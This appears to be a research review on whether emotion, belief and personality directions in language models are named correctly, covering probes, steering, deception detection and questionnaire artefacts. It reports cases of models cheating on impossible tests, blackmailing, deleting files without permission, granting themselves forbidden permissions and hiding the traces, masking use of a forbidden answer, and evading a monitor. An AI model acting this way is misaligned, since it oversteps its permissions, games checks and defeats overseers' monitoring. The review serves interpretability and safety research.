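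Such evidence is scarce for close synonyms. In Gemma 2 27B, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine of .987, where 1 would mean identical directions. Hollowell also looked at the 20 passages from ordinary text with the highest readings for each of 16 fear-related vectors. These 320 places contained only 72 different peaks, and in these passages the vectors behaved like a single detector of racing hearts. The model may still distinguish fright from terror in ways that these extreme examples do not reveal, but researchers with 171 named vectors have not necessarily found 171 separate concepts.

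Word choice might also explain some of the effects of steering. Sun and colleagues found that steering Llama towards higher arousal made it refuse far fewer harmful requests, with refusals on one test falling from 87 to 5 per cent. They suggest that steering has this effect by changing the likelihood of particular words, an explanation they call *lexical mediation*. Refusals tend to begin with words such as "sorry" and compliant answers with words such as "sure", and these words differ in valence and arousal. Steering would make one of these openings more likely, and the rest of the answer would follow from it.

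This explanation fits refusal better than blackmail or cheating, because a model can settle on a refusal in its first few words, while the blackmail and cheating came after long reasoning and several attempts. In the list problem, the model steered towards desperation also wrote in much the same tone as the unsteered one. Small changes in word choice could still have accumulated over that reasoning. Researchers could test this by fixing the probabilities of a few decisive words during steering and checking whether the model still cheats.

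## What has been found when a unit tracks a disputed label?

Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the "desperate" vector makes it cheat more often, so the vector evidently affects its behaviour. But Sofroniew and colleagues built and named the vector from stories that contain bounced cheques and blocked plans as well as desperate people, so it may track those circumstances rather than desperation. The same doubt applies to any unit that responds to items labelled "anger", because those items share more than the emotion.

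### Five readings of an "anger" unit

If a unit in a language model responds strongly to messages that annotators labelled "anger" and weakly to the rest, it could be responding to any of at least five things.

| The unit responds to | If so, we should find that | Evidence against this would be that |
|---|---|---|
| A surface cue, such as swearing | It responds to friendly swearing | It responds just as strongly to polite fury |
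| A labelling convention, such as counting every complaint as anger | It matches labels from annotators with the same instructions better than other labels | It matches labels from annotators with different instructions equally well |
| The concept of anger that people hold | It responds to anger in unfamiliar forms, and to calm essays about anger | It misses anger that almost any reader would recognise |
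| A situation that tends to go with anger, such as unfair treatment | It responds to a victim who is perfectly calm | It stays low for the calm victim and rises for anger without the usual cause |
| A state of the system itself | It follows the system's own condition, whoever the text is about, and affects behaviour across tasks | It rises as much for a fictional character's anger, or has no effect on behaviour |

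A unit may respond to several of these at once, so a test often shows how much one of them contributes rather than ruling it out.

Hollowell looked for surface cues by finding the token at which each of Gemma 2 27B's 171 emotion vectors peaked in ordinary text. About half of the peaks fell on a number, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a function word. Many of the numbers came from anonymised names, as in "NAME_1 was overjoyed", where the vector peaked on the digit. Random directions peaked on such tokens more often, 66 per cent of the time.

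The vectors responded to more than emotion words. Of the documents that activated them most, 148 contained the vector's own emotion word, but activation peaked on that word in only nine. The surrounding passages usually fit the emotion. The exceptions were "desperate" and "surprised", whose top passages mostly had no relevant emotional content. Both vectors responded strongly to a patent for a combustion engine.

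Researchers can also test a unit's name by generating new examples of what it describes. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this for image classifiers in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*. The images that most activated one neuron suggested two names, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". When the researchers generated new pictures of each, the neuron's activation rate was 0.98 for curly coats and 0.26 for beards. The original images could not have been used to choose between the names, because they had suggested both.

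This test works less well for anger. An image generator given the prompt "angry face" will probably draw a scowl, because its training pictures follow the same convention as the labels. New pictures can show that a unit responds to more than a quirk of the original collection, but they cannot separate the convention from the emotion. The Swedish and Japanese photographs offered a better test of convention because different teams had made them. The "angry" units in the two groups of networks had almost unrelated profiles.

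The remaining readings are harder to tell apart. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company offered only to selected partners, gives an example. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests.) Researchers repeatedly asked the model to choose the more helpful of two tasks, then compared the resulting ranking with how active its emotion vectors were just before it replied to each task. The emotion most strongly associated with helpful tasks was "desperate", with a correlation of .48.

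Helpful tasks plausibly activate this vector because help matters most to people in desperate situations, such as a business owner in the study's task set who missed a loan deadline while in hospital. The reading could reflect that person's emotion or only the circumstances. An auditor who took the vector for a state of the model would conclude that helpful tasks make the model desperate.

The same ambiguity affects text in which a model describes itself. In one reply, Mythos Preview wrote that it had something that functioned like resistance but was "not distress exactly". A second model judged that the reply expressed curiosity, but the readings for depression-related concepts were two standard deviations above their average. The high readings could be a sign of distress that the model did not express, or an ordinary result of writing about distress, since a sentence that denies an emotion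 still mentions it.

*The Pain Axis* (2026) reports that adding a "pain" direction to 25 models, while they answered prompts unrelated to pain, produced a consistent sequence of effects as the strength increased. This steering result doesn't settle whether anything in the models resembled being in pain, because a direction for the concept of pain could also change what a model writes.

### What an accurate probe shows

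A unit is selective if it responds more to items with one label than to the others. Selectivity shows a difference among the items tested. If all the angry messages contain swearing, a unit that responds to swearing will count as selective for anger. High probe accuracy shows that the label can be recovered from the activations, but the information used may again be swearing, and a flexible probe can also score higher by memorising examples.

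John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019 to deal with memorising. In their field, natural language processing, a probe might label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it fixed, so "dog" might always belong to class 3 and "run" to class 1. The labels follow no pattern, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word goes with which label. Hewitt and Liang defined the *selectivity* of a probe, as opposed to that of a unit, as

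accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Suppose a simple probe scores 97 per cent on parts of speech and 70 per cent on random labels, while a more powerful probe scores 97 and 93 per cent. The simple probe's result is much better evidence that the network had already organised words by part of speech, because the powerful probe could have learned nearly any labels.

A control task cannot show that a probe has learned the wrong thing. Swearing correlates with real anger labels but not with random ones, so a probe that relies on swearing will do well on the real task and badly on the control, which will give it a high score on Hewitt and Liang's measure.

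Later methods test whether the model uses the information. In *iterative null space projection*, the researcher trains a linear probe, removes its direction from the activations, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats this until no linear probe can recover the label. If the model's behaviour then changes, the model was probably using something in those directions. But Williams and colleagues cite the philosopher Harding's argument that this method does not distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from a confounding one. For example, removing everything that predicts "anger" also removes information about swearing.

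The size of the change matters too, since removing almost anything from a network's activations can damage its performance. Khan and colleagues therefore scaled the removal of their emotion directions:

*h*′ = *h* − *βPh*

Here *Ph* is the part of the activation *h* that lies within the space formed by the emotion directions, and *β*, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of it to remove. For each text, *β* was set so that the removal changed the activation by the same proportion as removing an equal number of random dimensions. Without this step, the emotion directions might appear important only because they account for more of the model's activity.

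Using only the readings on eight emotion directions, their probe could classify tweets as positive or negative with 89 per cent accuracy in one model and 91 in the other. Yet removing those directions reduced the models' accuracy only slightly more than the matched random removal did. Other directions may have carried the same information, and the matching may have left part of the emotion space in place. In either case, a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much a model depends on what the probe reads.

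### Why steering does not prove a name

Unlike a probe, steering gives evidence that a direction influences a model's behaviour, but it also needs controls. When Khan and colleagues steered their models' judgements of sentiment, at least one of 50 random directions had a larger effect than the pleasant–unpleasant direction built from the raw emotion vectors. That direction had a larger effect than all 50 only after they removed patterns common in neutral text. As controls in separate experiments on Mythos Preview, Anthropic used vectors built from irrelevant contrasts, such as a train arriving at a station versus leaving it.

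Such controls can show that a direction has an effect that an arbitrary one lacks. They cannot show that its name is right. Suppose that a model's tendency to cheat depends only on its reading along a direction *w*, which represents having no legitimate way to finish a task. Adding *αv* to the activations changes that reading by

*α*(*w* · *v*)

so any vector *v* that points partly along *w* will increase cheating. Let *w* be (1, 0) and let the "desperate" vector be (0.6, 0.8). Adding ten times the "desperate" vector raises the reading along *w* by 6. Cheating increases, although desperation as such has no influence in this model.

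A researcher could discover this by removing the part of the "desperate" vector that lies along *w*. Adding the remainder, (0, 0.8), would have no effect on cheating. In a real network nobody knows *w*, but researchers can compare rival names. They could build one vector for "desperate" and one for "out of options", remove from each the part it shares with the other, and steer with what remains. If only one remainder changes the rate of cheating, its name is better supported.

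A name can also fit a unit well and still mislead people about what steering will do. One SAE feature in Mythos Preview responded to unsafe and risky code. Anthropic's researchers steered with it in a session where the model had searched for login credentials it did not have. Subtracting the feature reduced the searching, as expected, and the model tried ordinary methods instead. But adding a moderate amount also reduced it, because the model more often declared the task unsafe and refused. The researchers think the feature represents both the risky action and its bad connotations, so adding enough of it triggers a refusal.

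### Functional emotions or situational contexts?

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) points out that Mythos Preview's emotion vectors could be named in more than one way, and sets out two hypotheses that both fit most of the published results. Anthropic had built these vectors in the same way as those for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

According to the *functional emotions* hypothesis, the model has internal representations that work somewhat like emotions and drive its behaviour. For example, when desperation would be relevant, the "desperate" vector becomes active, narrows the model's range of actions and makes extreme measures more likely.

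Under the *situational contexts* hypothesis, behaviour depends on representations of the problem the model faces, which might include how severe the constraints are, how likely it is that someone is watching, how many actions are available and whether their consequences are reversible. People use emotional language to describe such situations, so vectors built from emotional stories partly capture these representations. Steering with the vectors works when they overlap heavily with the representations, as in the example of *w* and *v*, and fails when the overlap is small. Emotion probes cannot detect anything at right angles to all 171 vectors.

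Peiris found support for the situational hypothesis in three parts of the system card, one of which concerns destructive actions. Anthropic's researchers took coding sessions in which the model had done serious damage without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting a colleague's work. They cut each session off just before the damage and had an earlier version of the model continue it. Adding vectors for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Adding vectors for frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, as did adding vectors for the traits "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical", which the researchers had built by comparing the model's activations when it played different personalities.

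Anthropic suggests that unpleasant emotions push the model to stop and think, as rumination does in people. Peiris objects that paranoia is an emotional state and perfectionism a personality trait, yet their vectors have the same effect. A simpler explanation is that both vectors move the model into a careful, risk-aware context. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the experiment lacks discriminant evidence that emotion causes the effect.

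In another example, Mythos Preview tried to prove an algebraic inequality that could not be proved. Its "desperate" reading rose during the genuine attempts, fell when it settled for a trivial special case, and jumped briefly when it doubted that this would work. Its "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings then rose as it confidently presented an incorrect final proof.

Peiris argues that these readings track the model's situation as it goes from having no path to having one, whether or not that path is legitimate. A satisfaction reading would be odd if it reflected an emotion, since the model had achieved nothing. Peiris also cites the earlier finding that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation made it cheat while its writing stayed composed, and argues that if desperation had caused the cheating, the model should have looked desperate.

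In two episodes, early versions of Mythos Preview covered up what they had done. In one, the model gave itself permissions it was not supposed to have, using code that disabled itself afterwards. In the other, it accidentally saw an answer it had been told not to look up, submitted it, and widened its margin of error so the result would not look suspicious. SAE features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active, but the system card gives no emotion readings for either episode.

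Peiris concludes that a single mechanism, in which the model does whatever fits the situation it represents, could explain all three kinds of episode. Under the functional emotions hypothesis, pleasant emotions would have to cause destruction, an unpleasant one would have to cause cheating, and an unidentified emotion, or none, would have to cause concealment. Peiris thinks the hypothesis would become hard to falsify if its defenders assigned a different emotion to each case.

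The choice of hypothesis affects how developers should make models safer. If emotions drive misbehaviour, developers can watch for desperation and steer towards calm, but if situations drive it, a calmer model may misbehave in a calmer tone. Peiris cites the desperation experiment as a case where steering changed the tone but not the behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues found the opposite, as Peiris's own note reports earlier. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating and left the tone much the same.

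### The case for the emotion reading

A defender of functional emotions can set feelings aside. In *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings*, Adolphs and Andler take emotions to be central states with causal connections, distinct from feelings. *We Don't Yet Know What Emotions Are* (2018) adds that researchers should treat emotions essentially as hidden variables inferred from several measures. On this view, stories, steering and behaviour provide the right kind of evidence, even if the model feels nothing.

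The hypothesis also allows unpleasant emotions to have different effects. In people, desperation can encourage extreme measures while nervousness encourages caution, and someone who is relaxed may be careless. The vectors roughly follow this pattern. In the blackmail scenario with Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding the "desperate" vector increased blackmail, and so did subtracting the "nervous" vector. Human emotions predict this difference between two unpleasant, agitated states better than a simple good–bad direction would.

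The wrong proof is also weak evidence against emotions. People feel satisfied when they think they have succeeded, and the model presented its proof with confidence. Cheating in a calm tone is also consistent with emotions, since people in desperate trouble can write orderly emails. Adolphs expects a central emotional state to have variable effects, which could include changing what a person does without changing their tone.

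The most direct evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated much less when Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the "desperate" vector, although the tests were still impossible. The situation in the text had not changed, so the model's behaviour did not depend on that text alone. Peiris can reply that subtracting the vector also weakened the model's representation of the situation. This may be right, but the dispute between the two hypotheses is then about an internal direction that nobody has isolated.

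The emotion vectors also show a consistent pattern during "answer thrashing", a failure in which a model keeps trying to write one word but produces another. Anthropic averaged the readings over 40 examples from Mythos Preview's training. The readings for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" jumped at the first wrong word, stayed high, and returned to normal when the model recovered. Those for "safe", "content" and "calm" did the reverse. A feature that represents the situation of a blocked goal could behave the same way. Still, it is notable that the vectors carried over at all, because they came from short stories about people and few human stories describe this kind of failure.

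Emotional language can also be useful even if not literally true. Anthropic used signs of negative affect in training to find badly framed tasks. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic argues that it may sometimes make practical sense to reason about models as if they had emotions. For instance, it suggests that teaching a model not to associate failed software tests with desperation could reduce cheating. Developers can test that prediction without settling what the vector represents.

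The names can still mislead an auditor who takes them literally. In Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, "enraged" readings tended to be higher for tasks the model preferred, with a correlation of .44. In Mythos Preview, "infatuated" readings tended to be higher for preferred tasks, with a correlation of .47. Across four models, preference correlated with arousal at .35 to .43 but had no consistent relation to valence. Anthropic concluded that the readings probably reflected heightened engagement and not necessarily positive affect.

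Peiris's alternative, that the model does what fits its situation, has a similar weakness. Nobody has yet extracted vectors for constraint severity or the likelihood of being watched and shown that they predict behaviour better than emotion vectors do. Until someone does, this alternative can be made to fit nearly any result, as can an explanation based on emotions when the interpreter can choose any emotion.

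The two hypotheses may also be less distinct than they seem. In appraisal theories of emotion, people become angry or afraid because of how they judge their situation, including whether something blocks their goals and how much control they have. Peiris's list of situational features closely resembles a list of appraisals. In a system without a body, desperation might consist mostly of a representation of having few options left and a great deal at stake.

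### Running both tools on the same episodes

Peiris mainly proposes measuring emotion vectors during the two cover-ups, where Anthropic reported only SAE features and written descriptions of the activations. If the emotion vectors' activity stays flat while features for concealment are strongly active, the structure that matters for safety lies outside the emotion vectors. If the two rise and fall together, Peiris would count this in favour of the emotion interpretation.

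The permissions episode allows another comparison within a single transcript. Anthropic had trained a version of the model to describe its activations in words. The descriptions suggested growing excitement while the model built its exploit, then mentioned only strategy, such as "cleanup to avoid detection". The situational hypothesis predicts that emotion readings will be high while the model builds the exploit and fade when it hides the evidence. The descriptions give a reason to test this prediction, but Anthropic warns that they can include invented details, so they cannot replace the test.

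Flat emotion readings would be important for monitoring, because they would mean that an auditor who watched only emotion vectors could miss a cover-up. They would be less useful for explaining why desperation predicts cheating elsewhere, since a person can hide evidence calmly and still panic during an exam. Matching readings would be ambiguous too, because the situational hypothesis already predicts some overlap. Two transcripts are also a very small sample.

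There is no clear boundary between what emotion vectors and SAE features represent, although the proposal assumes one. One SAE feature in Mythos Preview, which Anthropic called "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", became active when the model emptied some files because it had no tool to delete them. Another feature responded to complex intellectual tasks, and the emotion vectors most similar to it were "stimulated" and "inspired".

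Peiris also suggests measuring the angles between concealment features and emotion vectors, which requires no new episodes. For the unsafe-code feature, the closest vectors were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", with cosines of about .13, so each accounts for less than 2 per cent of the feature's squared length (.13² ≈ .017). But all 171 vectors together may cover far more of a feature than any one does. A better measure would be the share of the feature that lies within the space the vectors span together, compared with random spaces of the same size, as Khan and colleagues calculated for sentiment.

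Another proposed test checks whether SAE features for cheating activate before the "desperate" vector does. Peiris argues that if they activate first, or at the same time, desperation merely accompanies the situation. This does not follow if emotions depend on appraisals, because the model would then have to represent its predicament before anything like desperation could arise. An experiment could separate the two better by keeping the "desperate" activation low while the situational features rise, and then keeping the situational features low while the "desperate" activation rises.

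Researchers could also write stories in which a character's emotion doesn't match the situation. One story could be about a mountaineer who has run out of options and is calmly waiting to die, and another about a student who is frantic about an essay due in a month. A vector for desperation should respond more to the student's story, while a vector for narrowing options should respond more to the mountaineer's.

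Peiris recommends using both tools on simulated wars, and cites a study in which three leading models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. If a model escalates in a crisis with few options because that is what usually happens in stories about such crises, the escalation might produce no unusual emotion readings.

### Witches, phlogiston and anger

All these tests measure what a unit responds to. The psychologists' dispute about anger also raises the question of whether there is anything of the right kind for the unit to detect. A unit can represent a concept even when the concept matches nothing in nature. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist. A language model trained on their books could have a unit that responds to discussions of phlogiston and helps the model predict statements that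 charcoal contains a lot of it. We could reasonably say that the unit represents the concept, but it could not detect phlogiston itself.

The distinction between an emotion and the concept of it seems to protect much of the research on emotion vectors from this dispute. Psychologists who deny that anger has a biological signature still agree that people have a concept of it. *The Concept Is Not the State*, a constructionist essay, accepts that Anthropic found emotion concepts that influence a model's behaviour, but denies that this shows the model has emotional states. It also argues that researchers who start with 171 emotion words and find 171 vectors have rediscovered their own list.

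A unit can also detect something real under the wrong name. Suppose a model learns from old court records to predict who would be accused of witchcraft. Its "witch" unit might be very accurate, because it responds to whatever led neighbours to accuse each other. It would detect people likely to be accused, and calling them witches would repeat the accusers' mistake. Similarly, an "anger" unit may be good at detecting what observers call anger.

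Constructionists accept that people really do get angry, so anger is not quite like witchcraft. It is more like weeds, which a gardener can point out although they have no common biology. A weed detector could work well in gardens whose owners want the same plants removed, but fail in one where somebody grows dandelions for salad. If constructionists are right, an anger detector could work in the same limited way, and its accuracy would depend on how similar the people and situations are to those in its training examples.

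The same essay extends the constructionist argument: if people also make their emotions from learned concepts, a model's "functional" emotions are hard to distinguish from real ones. But in Barrett's theory the brain also regulates a body, and categorising a racing heart as anger is part of that regulation. A language model has learned the categories but has no body, so it lacks something the theory treats as essential.

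### Whose concept does the unit represent?

If a concept is vague, it may be unclear what a unit would have to match to represent it. Phlogiston had a role in a theory, so we can compare a unit with what chemists wrote about phlogiston. But people disagree about where anger ends and irritation begins, as the raters of Reddit comments showed.

Vague concepts still have clear cases. Nobody can say exactly how many centimetres make a person tall, but a unit that responded more strongly to short people than to tall ones would not represent tallness. A unit could also match the vagueness. If its activity were high for messages that nearly all raters call angry, low for messages that none call angry, and intermediate where raters disagree, it would fit ordinary usage better than a unit with a sharp boundary.

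This answer works when people share a concept with fuzzy edges, but not when they have different concepts. For example, if two groups disagree about what anger is, a unit that matches the average of their ratings could represent a concept that neither group holds. Fine distinctions are another difficulty. Gemma's vectors for "afraid" and "scared" are almost identical, so either one may represent fear, but there is little evidence that one represents being scared as distinct from being afraid.

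Williams and colleagues discuss a more general version of this problem from philosophy, asking what makes a representation stand for cats and not dogs or cat-shaped things. The answer might be what activates it, what behaviour it produces, which examples it was trained on, or how it relates to other representations. These criteria can conflict even for a concept as clear as "cat". They conflict more often for anger, because a unit could respond to insults, make a model's replies more hostile and be trained on examples that raters labelled inconsistently.

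The objection therefore succeeds against the simple claim that a unit represents anger. It has less force against a more specific claim, such as that a unit's activity follows a particular group of English speakers' judgements about which messages are angry, including messages without insults or swearing. Researchers can test that claim on new messages and new raters from the same group, even if psychologists never agree on what anger is.

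## Do deception, belief and personality raise the same problem?

Researchers can study emotion concepts without deciding whether a model has emotional states. A unit that matches English speakers' judgements about which messages are angry can be useful whatever anger turns out to be. Deception is different because an auditor wants to know whether the model itself is deceiving someone. A unit that responds to whatever readers associate with deception would also respond when the model writes a spy novel or summarises a fraud trial, so it would fail as a deception detector.

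### Why deception depends on beliefs

Williams and colleagues give the standard philosophical definitions. To deceive is to intentionally cause another agent to form a false belief, and to lie is to assert something one doesn't believe. A footballer who feints deceives without asserting anything. A novelist, a joker and someone who is honestly mistaken say false things without lying.

Suppose a model tells a customer that a refund has gone out when it hasn't. The model may have misread the database, which would be an error. It may have learned that this sentence tends to earn good ratings, which would be a habit. Or it may represent the refund as unpaid and say otherwise so that the customer stops asking, which would be deception. The transcript could be the same in all three cases, so annotators could agree perfectly that the statement is false and still have no evidence about which case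 it is.

Researchers could define deception by its effects alone, as any systematic tendency to leave people with false beliefs. This definition is useful for classifying harms. But as Williams and colleagues point out, researchers who hope to detect deception from a model's internals assume a definition that depends on the model's internal states as well as its effect on users.

### The search for clear examples

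To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they know are deceptive and others they know are honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody has a suitable set. They focus on *strategic deception*, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome.

A scale adapted from research on animals distinguishes kinds of deception. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it into the garden. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe, and only this counts as strategic. An experimenter can test whether the dog is more like the opossum or the poker player by changing what the owner seems to believe.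 If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it is probably acting from habit.

Many of the models used to test detectors may mislead without intending to, as an opossum does when it plays dead. One was trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice, and it probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about sleeper agents, which MacDiarmid and colleagues' probe detected easily. Another case is harder to classify. A model summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the pair for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which fooled the monitor, but it could have done this by planning or by reflex.

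Role-play causes a different problem. AI assistants have seldom deceived people unprompted, so researchers often give them a part to play. In one example from MASK, a test of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who knows of a security incident, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, while describing its ramrod posture and steady voice. The answer would count as dishonest under MASK, but Smith and colleagues suspect that the model was writing fiction. When they asked the model who was most likely to write such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real users.

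A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini kept answering as Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. After the MASK prompts, by contrast, a single instruction to stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity. If the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief, "I am Qwen" was false but honest, and a labeller who had established Gemini's belief in another conversation would have wrongly recorded it as a lie.

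Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems. Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whether or not it means to mislead anyone, but they would still have to identify its beliefs. They could train a false belief into a model, but would have to check that the training had worked. Or they could use cases where the model writes in its reasoning that it intends to mislead. These labels are clear, but a detector tested only on such cases might be responding to words about deception, and miss a model that doesn't write down its plans.

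Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, proposes a more direct test. A program could toss one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. It would trade and deny it a quarter of the time, although nothing in the program favours misleading anyone. To rule out this kind of accident, a researcher can compare false denials of a trade, which protect the gains, with false confessions, which achieve nothing. A model that favours falsehood only when it is useful is showing some sensitivity to the benefit of misleading people.

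In experiments on two families of open models, Shkolnikov found deceptive-looking behaviour without the mechanism it seemed to imply. In other experiments, what the recipient knew did affect the model's preference for a deceptive answer, as it would for the poker player. This is discriminant evidence, which a count of false statements doesn't provide. It doesn't show that the aim of deceiving was the model's own, since a prompt or training data may have supplied it.

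### Testing for beliefs before looking for them

Smith and colleagues treat a system as having a belief to the extent that assuming so helps predict its behaviour. This works well for animals because we know roughly what they want. If a hungry dog ignores a cupboard with food in it, the dog probably doesn't know the food is there. Researchers are much less sure what a language model wants, if anything. A chatbot also does little except talk, so researchers have few actions to compare with its statements.

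Decisions offer a partial substitute. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. If the stated probability reflected everything the model had used, the diagnosis would add no information about whether the patient had the condition. It did add information for every model in all four medical tasks, though often only a little. Adding the diagnosis reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 5 per cent for GPT-5 with extended reasoning and 15 per cent for the smaller Llama 4 Scout.

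Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single hidden number could account for many different answers. They tested nine models on three problems: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average. Each problem had 500 cases, with 16 questions per case. Three were about how likely the event was, and 13 required a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet.

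For every case, the researchers used some of the answers to infer a degree of belief *z* between 0 and 1, then used *z* to predict the others. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* + *β* log(*z* / (1 − *z*))

where *p* is the probability that the model says yes. The values of *α* and *β* are the same for every case, and *β* is positive, so a stronger belief must always make "yes" more likely. With *α* = 0 and *β* = 2, for example, a belief of 0.5 gives a 50 per cent chance of "yes" and a belief of 0.75 gives 90 per cent. This restriction matters because, with a sufficiently flexible formula, one number could encode any behaviour at all.

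For the most capable models, the predictions ranked between 80 and 95 per cent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one made no detectable difference. For the best models, just asking for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

The weaker models were also more sensitive to wording. A bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking if the chance of winning is above a third, so a consistent model should accept it in the same cases where it would follow an instruction to act at a probability of 33.3 per cent. Weaker models often needed more confidence to accept the bet than to follow the instruction. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

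This is close to what Cronbach and Meehl asked for, since the evidence is a pattern of relations between different kinds of answer. Interpretability researchers can use it to test whether a unit represents the model's belief that a patient is ill. The unit should track *z* across patients, and steering with it should shift the stated probability, the screening decision and the bet together. If steering changed only the stated probability, the unit would have more to do with how the model talks about likelihood than with what it believes.

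However, the method can't supply labels for deception. Smolin and Wilder gave the models no reason to mislead anyone, and they inferred beliefs from the models' own answers. A model that kept up a pretence across all 16 questions would appear to believe it. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their tests.

It is also unclear whether a belief belongs to the model as a whole or to a single conversation. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the resulting probabilities came from differences in the reasoning the model wrote before giving them. A belief may therefore belong to a single conversation, as Gemini's apparent belief that it was Qwen also suggests.

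### How researchers extract a personality trait

In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. To find one, a researcher needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The version of the procedure in *Persona Matters* (2026) uses five instructions that encourage the trait and five that encourage its opposite. The model answers 20 questions under both sets, and a second language model scores the answers out of 100 for showing the trait and for coherence. The researchers keep only answers that score at least 50 on both. Like the refusal direction, the persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers.

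Researchers express their concept of the trait in the description, which language models then interpret when they write the instructions, answer the questions and score the results. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied this approach to 240 traits, including "speculative", "dramatic" and "acerbic", and dropped those whose two sets of answers had scores that were too similar. This check shows that a model can act out a trait on request, but not that the trait is one of the ways models naturally differ.

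Finding a direction for a trait in a model is also weak evidence that psychologists have identified a real trait. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) extracted directions for the mental functions in Carl Jung's theory of types. That theory has far less support among personality researchers than the *Big Five* (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Models are trained on a great deal of text about both systems and can presumably imitate either.

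*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) instead scored fictional and real characters on each Big Five trait, then fitted directions that predicted the scores from the model's activations. These directions worked well as probes but less well for steering.

### Do personality tests work on language models?

The case for the Big Five in people rests on how their answers to questionnaires correlate. People who say they worry a lot also tend to say they are easily upset, and to deny that they stay calm. If language models have the same traits, their answers should correlate in the same way.

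*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) set out to establish the validity of personality tests for language models. It collected answers 1,250 times, varying the instructions and biographical descriptions. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) compared models with people on two common questionnaires. People's answers largely fell into the expected groups, but the models' answers had no meaningful structure.

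Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found a likely reason. They gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Some items, such as "I worry about things", indicate a high level of the trait, while others, such as "I keep my cool", indicate a low level. On a scale from 1 to 5, let *F* be a respondent's average answer to the first kind of item and *R* the average answer to the second. Then

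trait = 3 + (*F* − *R*) / 2

bias = (*F* + *R*) / 2 − 3.

A worrier who averages 4 on the worrying items and 2 on the calm ones has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that averages 4 on both has a trait score of 3, the middle of the scale, and a bias of 1 towards agreeing with any item. If the questionnaire had only worrying items, the worrier and the model would look equally neurotic.

Across people, *F* and *R* correlated at −.69 to −.82 on the five traits, as they should if people respond to what the items mean. Across models, the correlations were positive, from .61 to .81. Bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models, but 9 to 16 per cent between people. Closed models were less biased than open ones, but still biased.

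The models clustered near the middle of the scale on every trait. Bias may dominate because developers train all their assistants to have much the same character, which would leave little real variation to measure, but uniformly helpful and even-tempered assistants should have scored high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism.

The bias toward saying yes affects personality studies differently from Smolin and Wilder's study of belief. Smolin and Wilder compared 500 cases within each model. A model's tendency to say yes applies to every patient, so it can't explain why the model says yes to some and no to others. Personality studies compare one model with another, so any difference in how readily the models agree looks like a difference in personality.

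Models also differ in how readily they claim an inner life. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models and found that one dimension accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in scores. Models at one end were more likely to agree with statements about feelings and bodily sensations, and less likely to give socially desirable answers. Scores on a well-known empathy questionnaire had an absolute correlation of .95 with this dimension, so a model's result on that test may reflect how it has learned to talk about itself more than it reflects empathy. This interpretation is only partial, since human ratings of the items' content explained 22 per cent of the variation in how strongly items were related to the dimension.

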